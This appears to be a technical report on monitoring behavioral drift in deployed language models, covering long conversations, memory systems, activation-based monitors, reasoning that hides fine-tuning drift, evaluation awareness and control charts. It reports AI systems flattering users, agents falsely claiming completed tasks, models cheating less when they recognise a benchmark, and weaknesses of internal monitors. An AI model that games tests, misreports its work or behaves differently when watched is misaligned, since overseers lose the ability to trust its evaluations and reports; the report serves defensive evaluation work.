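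In October 2025 the researchers compared their results for OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest with those that another project, Spiral-Bench, had obtained in August from the same API endpoint and the same 14 scenarios. Harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior in August, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The endpoint's name had not changed, although "latest" suggests that OpenAI may update the model behind it.

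Each test had only 14 conversations per model, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A change in the judge or the simulated user is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both tests.

The results also depended on whether the researchers used the API or the ChatGPT interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the interface, and it suggested outside help one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation presents these API endpoints as the models used in ChatGPT, so an auditor could easily have assumed that the API results applied to ChatGPT's users.

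Averages over a whole conversation can also hide when a behavior occurs. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's timing is probably much better for a user whose delusions are getting worse.

### Three ways to score a later reply

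Researchers mostly score later replies with fixed rules, judges or embeddings, and each can give a misleading picture of harm.

A rule-based check takes little compute and gives the same reply the same score every time. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, four Claude models complied 17 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. Opus 4.1's compliance was 17.5 points lower, although the judge had found no drift in it.

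But a failed check may be harmless. In another test, Sonnet 5 met strict format requirements 82% of the time after a long session, and nearly all of its failures were correct answers inside extra formatting marks, like those GPT-4 put around its code in June 2023. Checks also miss problems they don't test for, so a check for French would give full marks to dangerous medical advice in French.

A judge can assess meaning, but a change in its scores may also reflect a harmless change in behavior. A model that names Python as its favorite language gets a low score in ContextEcho, yet few users would be worse off. The choice of judge can also change the sign of a small effect. Five judges' estimates of Sonnet 5's average drift ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, although they broadly agreed on which models drifted most.

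Judges can miss harm that is obvious only from the whole conversation. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to get help. The user eventually claimed to have called a crisis line, then to be in an ambulance, then in the hospital, while continuing to type. GPT-5 responded positively and seemed to take all of this at face value. A judge that counts suggestions of outside help would rate GPT-5's behavior highly.

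Embeddings allow a comparison with the first reply without anyone having to define good behavior. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at later turns. They define drift as

1 − cosine similarity between the embeddings of the first reply and the later one.

The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It also grows when a change is appropriate. A client who starts out anxious and gets good advice should describe different emotions by turn 20. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's later summaries of a conversation with an early one, over up to 200 turns. A correct summary has to change as the conversation does, so this measure would count some accurate updates as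 drift.

Embeddings can also miss important differences. In the debates that Ko and Geiping studied, Grok's replies came to resemble its opponents' in embedding space while its stance on the topic stayed extreme. Changing a dose in a reply from 5 mg to 50 mg might barely change the reply's embedding.

Direct questions can also miss drift, no matter how the answers are scored. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in character but showed less and less of the character in ordinary conversation. They therefore scored the conversation itself. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judges rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages.

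Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35 to 38%. Telling the model which behaviors had become too weak or too strong reduced it by 87%, though no method eliminated it. Reminders triggered by measured drift worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule, so in this experiment monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to correct it.

### Testing turn 50

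Testing single replies can't show how a model will behave at turn 50 of a conversation. Suppose the hypothetical assistant fails on 2% of questions in a new conversation but on 6% at turn 50. Its daily test asks 500 questions, each in a new conversation, so it will still produce only about 10 failures.

Even without drift, a low failure rate per reply can mean a high one per conversation. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 50 replies is

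1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The operator needs about 370 independent probes at each point to distinguish a 6% failure rate at turn 50 from 2% at turn 1. Generating 370 long conversations takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to generate fewer, copy each one several times, and ask each copy a different question. Probes that share a conversation are partly redundant, just as paraphrases of one question are. With ten probes per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as with independent probes. The operator would then need about 700 probes at turn 50 but only 70 conversations.

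After an update, the operator can also give the old and new versions the same saved conversations and compare their next replies, which removes much of the noise. But the new version is then continuing a conversation that the old one helped to write. If the new version would have started flattering the user at turn 5, a saved history of honest replies might hide the problem. The operator therefore also needs to generate some new conversations through the same product that customers use. Because GPT-5's behavior reversed within two months, the operator should repeat both tests regularly, even if the provider hasn't announced an update.

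## Drift through stored memory

Starting a new conversation removes the old one from the model's input, but a memory system puts part of it back. The simplest kind of memory is a user profile, a list of facts and preferences such as "is vegetarian". According to *PersistBench*, system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these products usually insert the whole list at the start of every conversation. Other systems insert a prose summary of earlier conversations, or only the notes relevant to the new question.

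Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also save records of their past tasks. When a new task arrives, the software finds records of similar tasks and adds them to the prompt as examples. Some agents also condense these records into rules or into reusable scripts called skills.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such notes can make one user's answers differ from another's. In its example, a user told an agent that discarding belongings is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent noted this preference in the user's profile. In a new session, the user requested a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent told the client to catalog every item. A user with an empty profile would probably have received the usual advice to sort belongings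 and discard some.

### User profiles and sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 US college students a chatbot for two weeks, and each student sent it 90 queries on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

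Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
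| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The prompt that introduced the profile also included an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain part of the increase. The study didn't test a neutral profile with the same instruction, which would have helped to separate the two effects. It did test synthetic chats of the same length as each history, with no personal details, and these alone raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

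The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so as written, the changes in the table describe only the 8 of 38 students who were neither. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups, but a study this small could easily miss one.

### What gets lost when software writes the notes

*Recalling Too Well* tested GPT-5.2 on 200 moral questions after simulated conversations in which a user defended the wrong answer. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with no context, it switched to the user's answer on 1.0% when asked again with no context, 5.7% when given the whole conversation, and 18.1% to 41.2% when given notes from three commercial memory services.

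The service with the highest rate, Mem0, added only 47 tokens of notes on average. Its notes tended to keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection, so the rate was almost the same whether or not the assistant had objected. If the user had conceded the point, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. The effect also depended on the subject. On science questions, GPT-5.2 switched less than 4% of the time with any of the three services.

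Agents that write their own notes have a similar problem. Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim in one session, and the agent answered three neutral questions in a new session. Its answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when it had saved the claim and in 35.6% when it hadn't.

Since the agents chose what to save, some of that gap may come from claims they would have believed anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 points among runs of the same task, and 25.3 points among runs of the same model in the same program. The newest models failed less often overall, but they too did worse after saving the claim (40.8% against 16.8%). GLM-5.1's failure rate also varied by program, from 69.6% in one to 20.7% in the other, so an operator should treat a change of memory software as an update to the served system.

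### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent's saved experience can weaken the effect of its safety training even when every task was harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it found. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. The researchers didn't test unrelated technical notes of the same length, which might also have lowered the refusal rate.

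Such changes can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations, and the agent seemed stable until round 60, when the number of unsafe answers jumped. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers asked only ten test questions every ten rounds, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

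Mistakes in stored records can spread to later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake, and the software could then save the new mistake as another example.

One agent in the study, which planned routes for a self-driving car, started with 180 correct records. It succeeded on 40.5% of tasks when it saved nothing new, 32.5% when it saved everything, and 50.9% when it saved only results that passed a check against the right answer. Deployed agents rarely have the right answer to check against. When a language model decided what to save, the agent succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, which was worse than saving nothing new.

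Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the rule has already shaped the records of later tasks, from which the agent may infer the same rule again. Their evidence for this loop is only a statistical association, but they also tested directly whether keeping rules does harm. Agents using Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks when they discarded each rule after use and 26.7% when they kept the rules. The difference was smaller with a Qwen coding model, at 96.0% and 92.7% respectively. An operator who finds a harmful rule would be safer restoring a copy of the memory from before the rule appeared than deleting the rule alone.

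Correct records can become harmful when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) silently changed details of simple tools, such as whether 1 or 4 meant the highest priority. When the documentation didn't explain the values, agents with no experience succeeded on 63% of tasks, those with current experience on 100%, and those with outdated experience on 23%. In 92% of the failures with outdated experience, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an operator who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of these failures.

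### Little evidence from real products

These experiments don't show how often memory causes drift for users of commercial assistants. Jain and colleagues studied real users but built the memory profiles with a simple method of their own, because commercial memory features aren't available through the API. *Recalling Too Well* tested commercial memory services, but with simulated users. *PersistBench* found that the median model failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy samples, but those samples came from a search for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and a sample counted as failed if any of three replies was bad, so the figure is almost useless for estimating how often failures happen in ordinary use.

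Evidence on differences between users is even scarcer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* that evaluators should replay the same change, such as a new version of a tool, across many users' stored memories. None of the existing tests they audited met all of their conditions, though they defined those conditions narrowly.

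### Replaying probes with three memories

An operator that stores users' memories can measure the drift directly if its privacy rules allow it. It copies a user's memory and sends the same probes in new conversations under three conditions: an empty memory, the copied memory, and a neutral memory of the same size. The neutral memory should have the same format and instructions as the user's, but its notes should be irrelevant to the probes. It serves the same purpose as filler in tests of long conversations.

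Suppose the invented assistant fails on 2% of probes with an empty memory, 3% with a neutral one, and 30% with one particular user's memory:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral minus empty | 1 point | The effect of having any notes, and instructions to use them |
| Actual minus neutral | 27 points | The effect of what this user's notes contain |
| Actual minus empty | 28 points | The total effect on this user |

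Here the operator should look for the cause in the content of the notes. If most of the rise had also appeared with the neutral memory, rewriting the instructions or inserting fewer notes would be a better remedy.

Two papers offer precedents for a neutral control. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts the rate of degraded tool use with neutral memories from the rate with biased ones. *PersistBench* swapped memories at random between samples, which cut inappropriate use of unrelated memories by a factor of 2 to 12. Another user's memory is more realistic than invented notes, but it may not be neutral, because it may contain opinions on the subject of a probe.

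If the system inserts only notes that match the question, a neutral store may add nothing to the prompt. The operator should therefore match the amount of text that reaches the model, not the size of the store. It should also freeze each copy, as Wang and colleagues did in their evaluations, so that the probes don't create new memories. A frozen copy can't reveal mistakes in how the system writes notes, so testing for those requires replaying the earlier conversations too.

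Tests of drift through stored memory should use memory from the agent's own experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote an agent's past record themselves, they included a step that checked the result, and the agent copied it. Outdated experience then appeared to lower success by only 11 points, compared with 54 when the agent had gained the experience itself.

After an update, the operator should test the old and new versions with the same saved copies of the memory. Otherwise, the operator could mistake the effects of notes added between tests for effects of the update. The operator should also keep the original copies as a fixed baseline for later comparisons.

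### Separating personalization from drift

Some differences between the conditions are appropriate. A vegetarian's profile, for example, should change the recipes an assistant suggests. Before the test, the operator should decide which memories ought to affect the answer to each probe, and how. If the probe asks about a medicine, a recorded allergy should change the answer, but the user's mistaken belief about the safe dose shouldn't.

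The test also needs probes on which ignoring the memory counts as a failure, or an assistant could get a perfect score by never using it. *PersistBench* includes 100 of these. GPT-4o used irrelevant memories on 13% of the samples designed to elicit that error, but failed to make full use of relevant memories on 53% of the probes that required them. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 18% and 2%. Stricter filtering can trade one failure for the other. Raising the similarity threshold for inserting a memory cut inappropriate use from 50% to 0%, but raised failures to use relevant memories from 20% to 97%.

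Personalization is harder to judge when a question has no agreed answer. Jain and colleagues asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding a student's chat history didn't significantly change the average rating, but the students gave the two replies different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of those differences must be chance, though we don't know how many, because the students never compared two replies written without the history. Others may be real changes that canceled out in the average, as flips can.

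### The users an average hides

An average can also conceal a few users with severe drift. Suppose the invented assistant has 1,000 users. For 980 of them it fails on 2% of probes, but for the other 20 their memories have raised the rate to 30%. The average is

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.56%.

If the operator runs 500 probes a day, each with a randomly chosen user's memory, it will see about 13 failures instead of 10. That increase is within the ordinary daily variation, even though the assistant is failing at 15 times the expected rate for 20 users.

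The operator therefore needs to track the upper tail of drift across users, such as the 99th percentile or the share of users whose failure rate has risen by more than 10 points. The choice of percentile matters because, in this example, the 95th percentile is still 2%, while the 99th is 30%.

Measuring each user separately is noisier, and the highest of 1,000 readings will be high partly by luck. Suppose the operator sends 25 independent probes per user and flags anyone with three or more failures. This will catch about 99% of the users with severe drift, but also flag about 13 of the 980 healthy ones. Sending the flagged users' assistants a second set of 25 probes will clear nearly all the false alarms. Only users flagged again need the full comparison with empty and neutral memories.

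Screening all 1,000 users would take 25,000 probes, or 50 days at 500 a day. A random sample of 100 users would take five days and have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20.

The probes also have to cover the topics in the stored memories. A false belief about vaccines probably won't affect answers about tax, so a general set of probes could miss it. The operator can add questions based on each user's own notes, as Mao and colleagues did with their users' claims. The operator should report those results separately, because results from users who get different questions aren't directly comparable.

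## Readings from inside the model, and when they disagree with its answers

The tests described so far measure a model's replies. Anyone with the weights can also look at the numbers the model computes before it replies, and these sometimes shift while the replies stay the same.

### From activations to a reading

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. A model with 7 to 9 billion parameters has about 4,000 activations per token in each layer. Many traits, such as honesty or flattery, correspond roughly to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list rather than a single number.

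To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, usually by giving the model opposite system prompts. They average the activations in each group and compare the averages:

direction = (average with the trait − average without it) / length of that difference.

The reading is the projection of the model's activations onto this direction. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products gives the reading.

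Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) in flattering replies and (1, −3) in the others. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the flattery direction, (0.6, 0.8). If an update moves the model's average activations from (2, 1) to (3, 2), the flattery reading rises from 2.0 to 3.4. If the update moves them to (6, −2) instead, the activations have changed much more, but the reading is still 2.0 because it measures only change along the flattery direction.

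### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies this method to a model's whole character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge removed the replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the average activations over the remaining replies represented that role. The axis is the model's average activations when it answers as itself, minus the average over all the roles. A high reading means the model is close to its usual character as an assistant.

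Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Readings stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Anthropic's summary of the work lists the messages that most often preceded a fall, including emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

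The user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The reading therefore depends more on what the user has just asked than on gradual drift. This may partly explain why Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions while readings on the axis moved little. Ding and colleagues interrupted the sessions to ask the model about itself, whereas the axis readings came from replies about code.

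To relate the readings to harm, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions and took a reading from each of the 2,750 replies. They then followed each reply with 440 harmful requests. The farther a reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore explains only about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the assistant end rarely complied. Farther away, the role mattered too. The angel and demon roles were about equally distant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

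Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes its behavior. Whenever a reading fell below a set floor, the researchers raised the activations just enough to bring it back to the floor. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of earlier readings because that level gave the best balance of safety and ability among the settings they tried.

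### Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen's group used the vectors to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning and to prevent such changes during training.

A direction's name can overstate what it measures. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the sycophancy direction scored only 0.57 at distinguishing advice that centered on pushback from advice that had none, against 0.5 for guessing. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) warns that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a shift along one could reflect a change in how readily the model refuses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*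 (2026) treats persona vectors as a useful summary of a trait, not a full account of the mechanism behind it.

Combining several directions can help. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The aim was to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

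They took their readings from prompts, before the model had written anything. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that opposed it, paired each with 30 questions, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. During fine-tuning, they paused every ten steps, ran 115 neutral prompts, and calculated how far each of the seven readings had shifted from the original model. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned replies from the seven shifts, and flagged any version with a predicted rate above 6%.

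On training data it had not seen, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. A monitor based on a single persona vector, for evil, missed 8 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones, but it also used a different statistical model. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the seven traits with the same simple linear method as the persona vector, the resulting monitor missed 36 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 53 safe ones. Much of the original monitor's advantage therefore came from its more flexible statistical model.

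The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it fired before the replies became misaligned in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. Its benefit is that reading activations on 115 prompts takes much less compute than generating and judging replies at every checkpoint.

The monitor also needs to be calibrated on the model it will be used on. It missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model when applied unchanged. Calibrating it on that model's own training runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Even recalibration didn't make the monitor reliable when a model was misaligned before monitoring began.

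### What reasoning hid

Kaplan used this project's published code to take internal readings from the models trained on varying shares of harmful medical advice. All versions had the same amount of training on the same questions, and only the share of harmful answers differed. Kaplan tested each version of Qwen3.5-9B on the self-interest questions with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The table shows drift in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, relative to the version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the power-seeking reading had moved from that version toward the one trained only on harmful advice.

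| Harmful share | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice drifted by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30.4 points. The model also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off. The equivalence bound of 2.9 points on drift therefore holds only with reasoning on.

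The 30.4-point figure is imprecise, since two later runs of the same comparison gave 20.9 and 22.9 points. At the 75% dose, behavior with reasoning off had made 71% of its full shift in the table, the same as the internal reading, but only 53% and 59% in the later runs. The internal readings are noisy too. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking, so the table's reading of 20% at the lowest dose is barely larger than the difference between seeds. The overall pattern is still clear, because the internal readings and behavior with reasoning off both shifted steadily as the dose rose, while answers given after reasoning hardly changed until the 90% dose.

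Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 18.6 points at 75% harmful and 30.6 at 100%. At 75%, its behavior had therefore made only 61% of its full shift, while its internal reading had made 94%, so the two agreed more on direction than on size. Kaplan describes both as near their full shift by that point, which is accurate only for the internal reading.

### How much reasoning it takes

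To measure how much reasoning hides the drift, Kaplan stopped the model after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. The figures are again points of drift on self-interest, measured against the correct-advice version under the same token limit.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 | −4.4 | −16.9 |

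At the 75% dose, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens hid about four-fifths of the drift, even though that limit cut off most of its reasoning before it finished.

One possible explanation is that the model reached a self-interested conclusion in its reasoning and then wrote an acceptable answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this pattern in a different model. Kaplan scored the reasoning separately and found the pattern in only 6 of 349 replies at the 75% dose. At 100%, the opposite was more common, with acceptable reasoning followed by a self-interested answer in 22 of 335 replies. Kaplan's check shows no sign of concealment, but it is rough because the classifier was designed for answers.

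Kaplan considers three other explanations, which could all be partly right. The first is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers when it doesn't reason. If so, anything that puts the model into its reasoning mode should hide some drift, even meaningless text. To test this, Kaplan filled the reasoning phase with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, drift fell from 22.9 points to about 15 with filler and to 4.7 with real reasoning. But only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

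Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training override the newer habit, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than filler. Training the model on the same advice with reasoning included would help separate these two explanations. If the hiding came only from the difference between modes, it should then disappear.

The remaining explanation is a ceiling. Reasoning made every version behave better, including the one trained on correct advice, which rose from 84.4% acceptable answers with no reasoning to 93.9% with 256 tokens. Differences shrink near the top of a scale. Kaplan concludes that this accounts for only part of the effect, but the part may be large. Suppose 256 tokens of reasoning multiplied the odds of an acceptable answer by the same factor for every version. From the correct-advice version, that factor is

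(93.9 / 6.1) / (84.4 / 15.6) ≈ 2.8.

It would raise acceptable answers in the 75% version from 63.5% to 83.2% and shrink the drift from 20.9 points to 10.7. The measured drift was 4.7 points, so the ceiling could account for about 10 of the 16 hidden points. At the 100% dose, the same calculation gives a drift of 24.3 points, close to the measured 20.4. Even with the ceiling effect, the drift is still hidden from a tester, who will see almost none in a model that behaves much worse once someone turns off its reasoning to save money.

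In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked again. This probably hid some of the drift, because the longest reasoning seemed to show more of it. Running out of tokens was also a sign of change. The original Qwen almost never did so, while the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the probes. An operator can count unfinished replies without a judge, but the count doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

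### Readings that move without the harm they name

Internal readings can also raise a false alarm. Training Qwen on correct medical advice raised its power-seeking reading, but its answers on self-interest became no worse. The correct advice raised the reading by about two units for every further unit added by harmful content, so an alarm set one unit above the original model would fire after either kind of training.

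The reading was a false alarm about power-seeking, but the model's safety had weakened in another way. The same correct advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning was off, and Llama's by 19 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but the drops are large.

Nghiem and colleagues ran a similar control with advice about extreme sports, training each model once on dangerous answers and once on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training shifted the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, though misaligned replies never exceeded 0.5%. The pattern across the seven traits still separated the two kinds of training well, missing 6.2% of dangerous versions and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

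A matched harmless training run is a control, like filler in a long conversation or a neutral memory. It shows how much of the shift comes from the intervention itself. A company that fine-tunes its own model can train this second version, but one that receives finished weights from a provider usually can't because it doesn't have the training data.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass the test and still fail in ordinary use. Many models can at least tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

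Two judges rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is only weak reassurance, because with 30 questions a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.36 in either direction. Kaplan also had no questions from real users to compare the probes with.

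Kaplan then counted how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11 to 15% of probes. When the prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges, the figure rose to 75%, but the answers didn't drift.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of the models' replies to test questions gave no sign that they had recognized a test, and the internal reading barely predicted which replies gave such a sign (the correlation stayed below 0.19). In June 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and did not always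 verbalize it.

Recognizing a test can improve a model's behavior, worsen it, or leave it unchanged. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, told 35 open models that a grader would assess their response. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. It fell slightly more, to 12.2%, when the models were told that the situation was real, so the drop may have had little to do with being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured raised the score substantially, and naming the wrong objective lowered it.

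Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that labeled the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer version therefore cheated 23 points less than the older one without the line and 46 points less with it, so half of the apparent improvement with the line came from the newer model's stronger reaction to the label. peralice calls this quick experiment on one task tentative, but it shows that using the same probes before and after an update doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the update changes how the model responds to being tested.

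Developers have begun to look for evaluation awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

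No behavioral test can rule the problem out. Take two models that give the same replies to every prompt they recognize as a test, one of which behaves worse everywhere else. If they recognize every probe, their results will be identical, however many questions the operator asks. If they recognize most probes, the test will reveal only part of the difference. Suppose the invented assistant fails 2% of the questions it recognizes as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognizes 90% of the probes, the measured failure rate is

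0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%,

while users who ask ordinary questions see 10%.

Kaplan recommends drawing probes unpredictably from real use. This makes them harder for a model to recognize, but it can't prove that the model never does. One outside evaluator declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. Internal readings are another possible defense, but neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested them on a model that was deliberately hiding its drift.

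### Choosing which reading to act on

Behavior is usually better evidence than internal readings for deciding whether to halt a model, because behavior is what reaches users. The test has to run with the settings users get, including the amount of reasoning. If the product sometimes shortens or skips reasoning, the operator needs to test those settings too. For a customer who has only API access, testing with reasoning off is also the best substitute for internal readings, if the API allows it.

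An internal reading is more useful for deciding where to look than for showing that a model has drifted harmfully. It becomes good evidence of harmful drift once the operator has calibrated it on the same model, compared the update with a matched harmless one, and repeated the training with different seeds to measure how much the reading varies. If such a reading shifts while the answers stay the same, the operator should test again with less reasoning and with probes taken from real conversations before treating the model as safe.

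When the answers get worse but the reading doesn't change, the operator should treat the decline as real. The drift may be along a direction that nobody is monitoring, or it may arise after the point where the software takes the reading, as it would have with the compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025.

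## Turning repeated measurements into an alarm

An operator who measures a model every day has to decide each day whether the latest result calls for action. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs addressed this problem for factories in the 1920s with the control chart, designed to separate ordinary variation in manufactured goods from variation with a specific cause, such as a worn tool. The chart plots one measurement per batch, with a line at the usual average and limits on either side, typically three standard deviations away. When a point falls outside the limits, engineers look for a cause. This approach became known as statistical process control, and Xie argues that operators should monitor deployed language models the same way.

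### A limit of 20 failures

The invented assistant averages 10 failures a day when healthy, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Three standard deviations above the average is 19.4, so the alarm goes off at 20 failures. A healthy model has 20 or more failures on 0.31% of days, and a model that has drifted to a 3% failure rate has that many on 12.1% of days.

An alarm rule can be judged by its mean time between false alarms and its detection delay. The mean time between false alarms, which statisticians call the in-control average run length, is how long the rule runs on average on an unchanged model before it fires. The detection delay is the time from the start of a real shift to the alarm. If the days are independent, each is one divided by the daily chance of an alarm, measured before the shift for false alarms and after it for the delay. The chart therefore gives a false alarm about every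 320 days and takes about 8 days to catch the drift.

These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. The chance of a false alarm in any given month is about 9%, and about 7% of drifts to 3% would still be undetected after three weeks.

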